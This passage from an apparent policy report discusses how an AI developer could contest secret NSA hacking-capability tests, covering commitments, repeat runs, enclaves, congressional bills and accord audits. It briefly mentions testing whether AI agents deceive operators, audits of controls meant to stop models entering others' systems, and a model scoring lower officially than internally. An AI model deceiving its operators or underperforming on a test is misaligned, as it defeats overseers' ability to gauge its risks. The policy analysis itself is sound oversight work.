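- its commercial advantage from early access would be in proportion to the public benefit;
- it will log how it uses the model and take responsibility for that use.

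An organisation that is a customer of the developer would be eligible, but could not be chosen for that reason. Liu estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million and less than $1 million a year for later revisions.

A rural hospital that the government had passed over could compare itself with the criteria and complain of unequal treatment without needing classified information. The third criterion would be hard to apply, because officials would have to weigh a bank's expected profit against a public benefit that nobody can measure precisely. Still, vague criteria would be better than none. Liu cites a group that CISA set up in 2021 to work with companies on cyber defence, whose first members were mostly the largest cloud and security firms. The group never published clear criteria for joining, and CISA's own advisers told it to explain them better.

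### Five technical checks

Other methods would reduce how much people have to trust the assessor. The administration hasn't said whether the NSA uses any of them.

| Method | What it reveals | Fault it could catch | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published description with sample tasks | How the test works, with a few examples | A bad scoring rule or some broken tasks | Anyone |
| Release of retired tasks | The tasks and scoring from old tests | Broken tasks and bad scoring in past decisions | Anyone, but only later |
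| Cryptographic commitment | A short code | A threshold or task that officials changed after the test | A developer, with help from a judge or cleared assessor |
| Repeat run by a second team | Whether the result holds up | Bad luck, a faulty machine or a misread attempt | A developer that can request it |
| Secure computation | The score | Tampering, or use of the wrong model version | The developer and the tester |

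**Sample tasks.** CAISI, now called CAISSI, has already taken part in something similar. It worked with the company Scale AI to build DualChem, a benchmark of risks from AI in chemistry, which Scale published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge those risks. The partners published its size and main scores but held out the data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July on a NIST platform that also grades models on exclusive data. A test can therefore be described publicly while its tasks stay secret, at least if the test is unclassified.

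Randomly chosen samples show more about the hidden tasks than samples the office picks itself, because the office would naturally publish its best tasks. Suppose 10 of its 50 hacking tasks are impossible. A random sample of five would include at least one of them 69% of the time, and a sample of ten 92% of the time. The office would have to replace any real tasks it published, and some might reveal techniques that the NSA wants to keep secret. It could write harmless examples instead, but those would not show whether the real tasks work.

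**Retired tasks.** If officials declassified old tasks, outsiders could audit them as thoroughly as OpenAI audited public coding benchmarks. If the audit found that a broken task had pushed an earlier Larkfield model over the threshold, Larkfield couldn't recover the lost month, but it could ask for a closer look at its next result. Officials would have to review each task before declassifying it, and might withhold for years any tasks based on live vulnerabilities or current methods. Officials could also release only the tasks that had worked well.

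**Cryptographic commitment.** Before the test, the office could put the tasks, scoring rule and threshold in one file, add a long random number, and publish a short code computed from the file by a hash function. Changing any character of the file would produce a completely different code, and with a good hash function there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's code. The random number stops someone who knows most of the file from guessing the rest and checking the guess against the code.

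If Larkfield later suspected that the office had lowered the threshold from three successes to two, a judge or cleared assessor could ask for the file and recalculate its code. A match would prove that the file existed before the test and hadn't changed, but not that three was a sensible threshold, that the tasks worked or that the office had used that file. The office could cheat by publishing several codes for files with different thresholds and producing whichever file suited it, so it should publish only one code per model. Larkfield could send the office a code for its model's weights, which would help settle any dispute over which version the office tested. These steps would cost almost nothing and leak nothing useful to an attacker.

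**A second team.** Repeating the test is the simplest way to reduce the effect of chance, but the rule for combining the results matters. The table assumes, as before, that the office wants to catch models with a true success rate of at least 30%.

| Rule | Chance of restricting a model with a 20% success rate | Chance of passing a model with a 40% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run of ten, with a threshold of three | 32% | 17% |
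| Two runs of ten, and the model must reach three in both | 10% | 31% |
| Both runs together, with a threshold of six out of twenty | 20% | 13% |

Larkfield would prefer the second rule, which protects developers but passes more dangerous models. The third rule reduces both kinds of error.

A second team that used the same tasks and scoring code would repeat any mistakes in them. To catch such mistakes, it would have to read the transcripts and score the attempts itself. The UK's AISI would be an obvious choice for the second team because it already tests American models. However, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody has said publicly whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The repeat run would add little delay if the two teams worked at the same time, but it would roughly double the cost.

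**Secure computation.** Every extra assessor gives spies another place to steal the tasks or the model's weights. The developers' own security may not be strong enough either. Daily Sabah cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report.

A secure enclave could let the test go ahead without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its data in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and it can produce a signed record of the program it is running. Larkfield would send in its weights and the office its tasks, both encrypted, and only the score would come out. Both sides would have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some earlier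 enclaves. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the need for that trust, but it is much too slow for a large model in a test as long as AISI's.

The enclave would also hide the transcripts, which is a more basic problem. If ten of the tasks were impossible, the enclave would certify a score that was correctly calculated but misleading, and neither side could see why the model had failed. The two sides could agree in advance to let a cleared assessor open the transcripts if either disputed the result.

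### The bills in Congress

Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress would set up civilian testing or audits, which would not directly check the NSA's benchmark. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed rules. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model. They could black out parts, for example to protect trade secrets or national security. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to check the largest developers. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

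The bill sets a public threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (Office of Representative Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Larkfield could work out from its own records whether it had crossed it. It could still call the threshold arbitrary, because the computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how well the model can hack.

The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves a lot to the secretary's judgement. But a suspension would be a binding order, so Larkfield would have a good case in court that it was entitled to notice and reasons.

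The quality of the private checks would depend on rules that nobody has written yet. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for establishing the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions and leaving that official to write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding for the private organisations. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. At that point, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of 11 related bills had reached the House floor.

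On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI safety legislation. NIST would set standards, government and private testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Unlike the NSA's reported framework, hers would cover open models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who thought that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said the means of enforcement were still undecided.

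It also calls for a way to challenge AI-influenced decisions on matters such as jobs or credit, for the people those decisions affect, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Someone whose bank had refused a loan on an AI system's advice might use it, but Larkfield could not use it to dispute a test.

Other bills would strengthen civilian testers. Cantwell has co-sponsored a bill to establish NIST's AI centre in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. A House Science Committee (2026) bill would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of becoming law. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. That bill's definitions include AI systems that "could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, so a developer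 could not rely only on a low score for the current version.

A civilian tester that published its results would let outsiders compare them with the NSA's decisions. If the tester found that Larkfield's model was much weaker at hacking than a rival's, but the NSA had designated only Larkfield's, Larkfield would have evidence of a bad test or unequal treatment. The NSA might have a good explanation, such as a classified task that measured a different skill, but officials would at least have a specific discrepancy to explain.

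### What the Accord's auditors would check

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promises external audits. According to Crowell & Moring, the auditors will assess whether each company's controls and monitoring work. These are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems, among other things. A committee of the company's own board will receive the auditors' reports.

Besides hiring the auditors, the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and announce a process for controlling their models by the end of 2026. CNA reports that they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The accord says only that it may make sense to put the steps into law "over time".

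These audits could catch weak safeguards or a developer that ignored its own rules, but not a broken task, a bad scoring rule or an arbitrary threshold in the NSA's test, because the auditors would be examining the companies. Larkfield's auditor could review the office's decision only if the office agreed to share the evidence.

The auditors might occasionally find signs of a wrongful pass. Suppose Larkfield's model succeeded in two of ten attempts in the office's test, but the auditor found internal records of it succeeding in seven of ten with better tools. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, which would make such a discovery more likely. But an auditor under the accord would report the records to Larkfield's board, and the company would have little reason to share them with the NSA.
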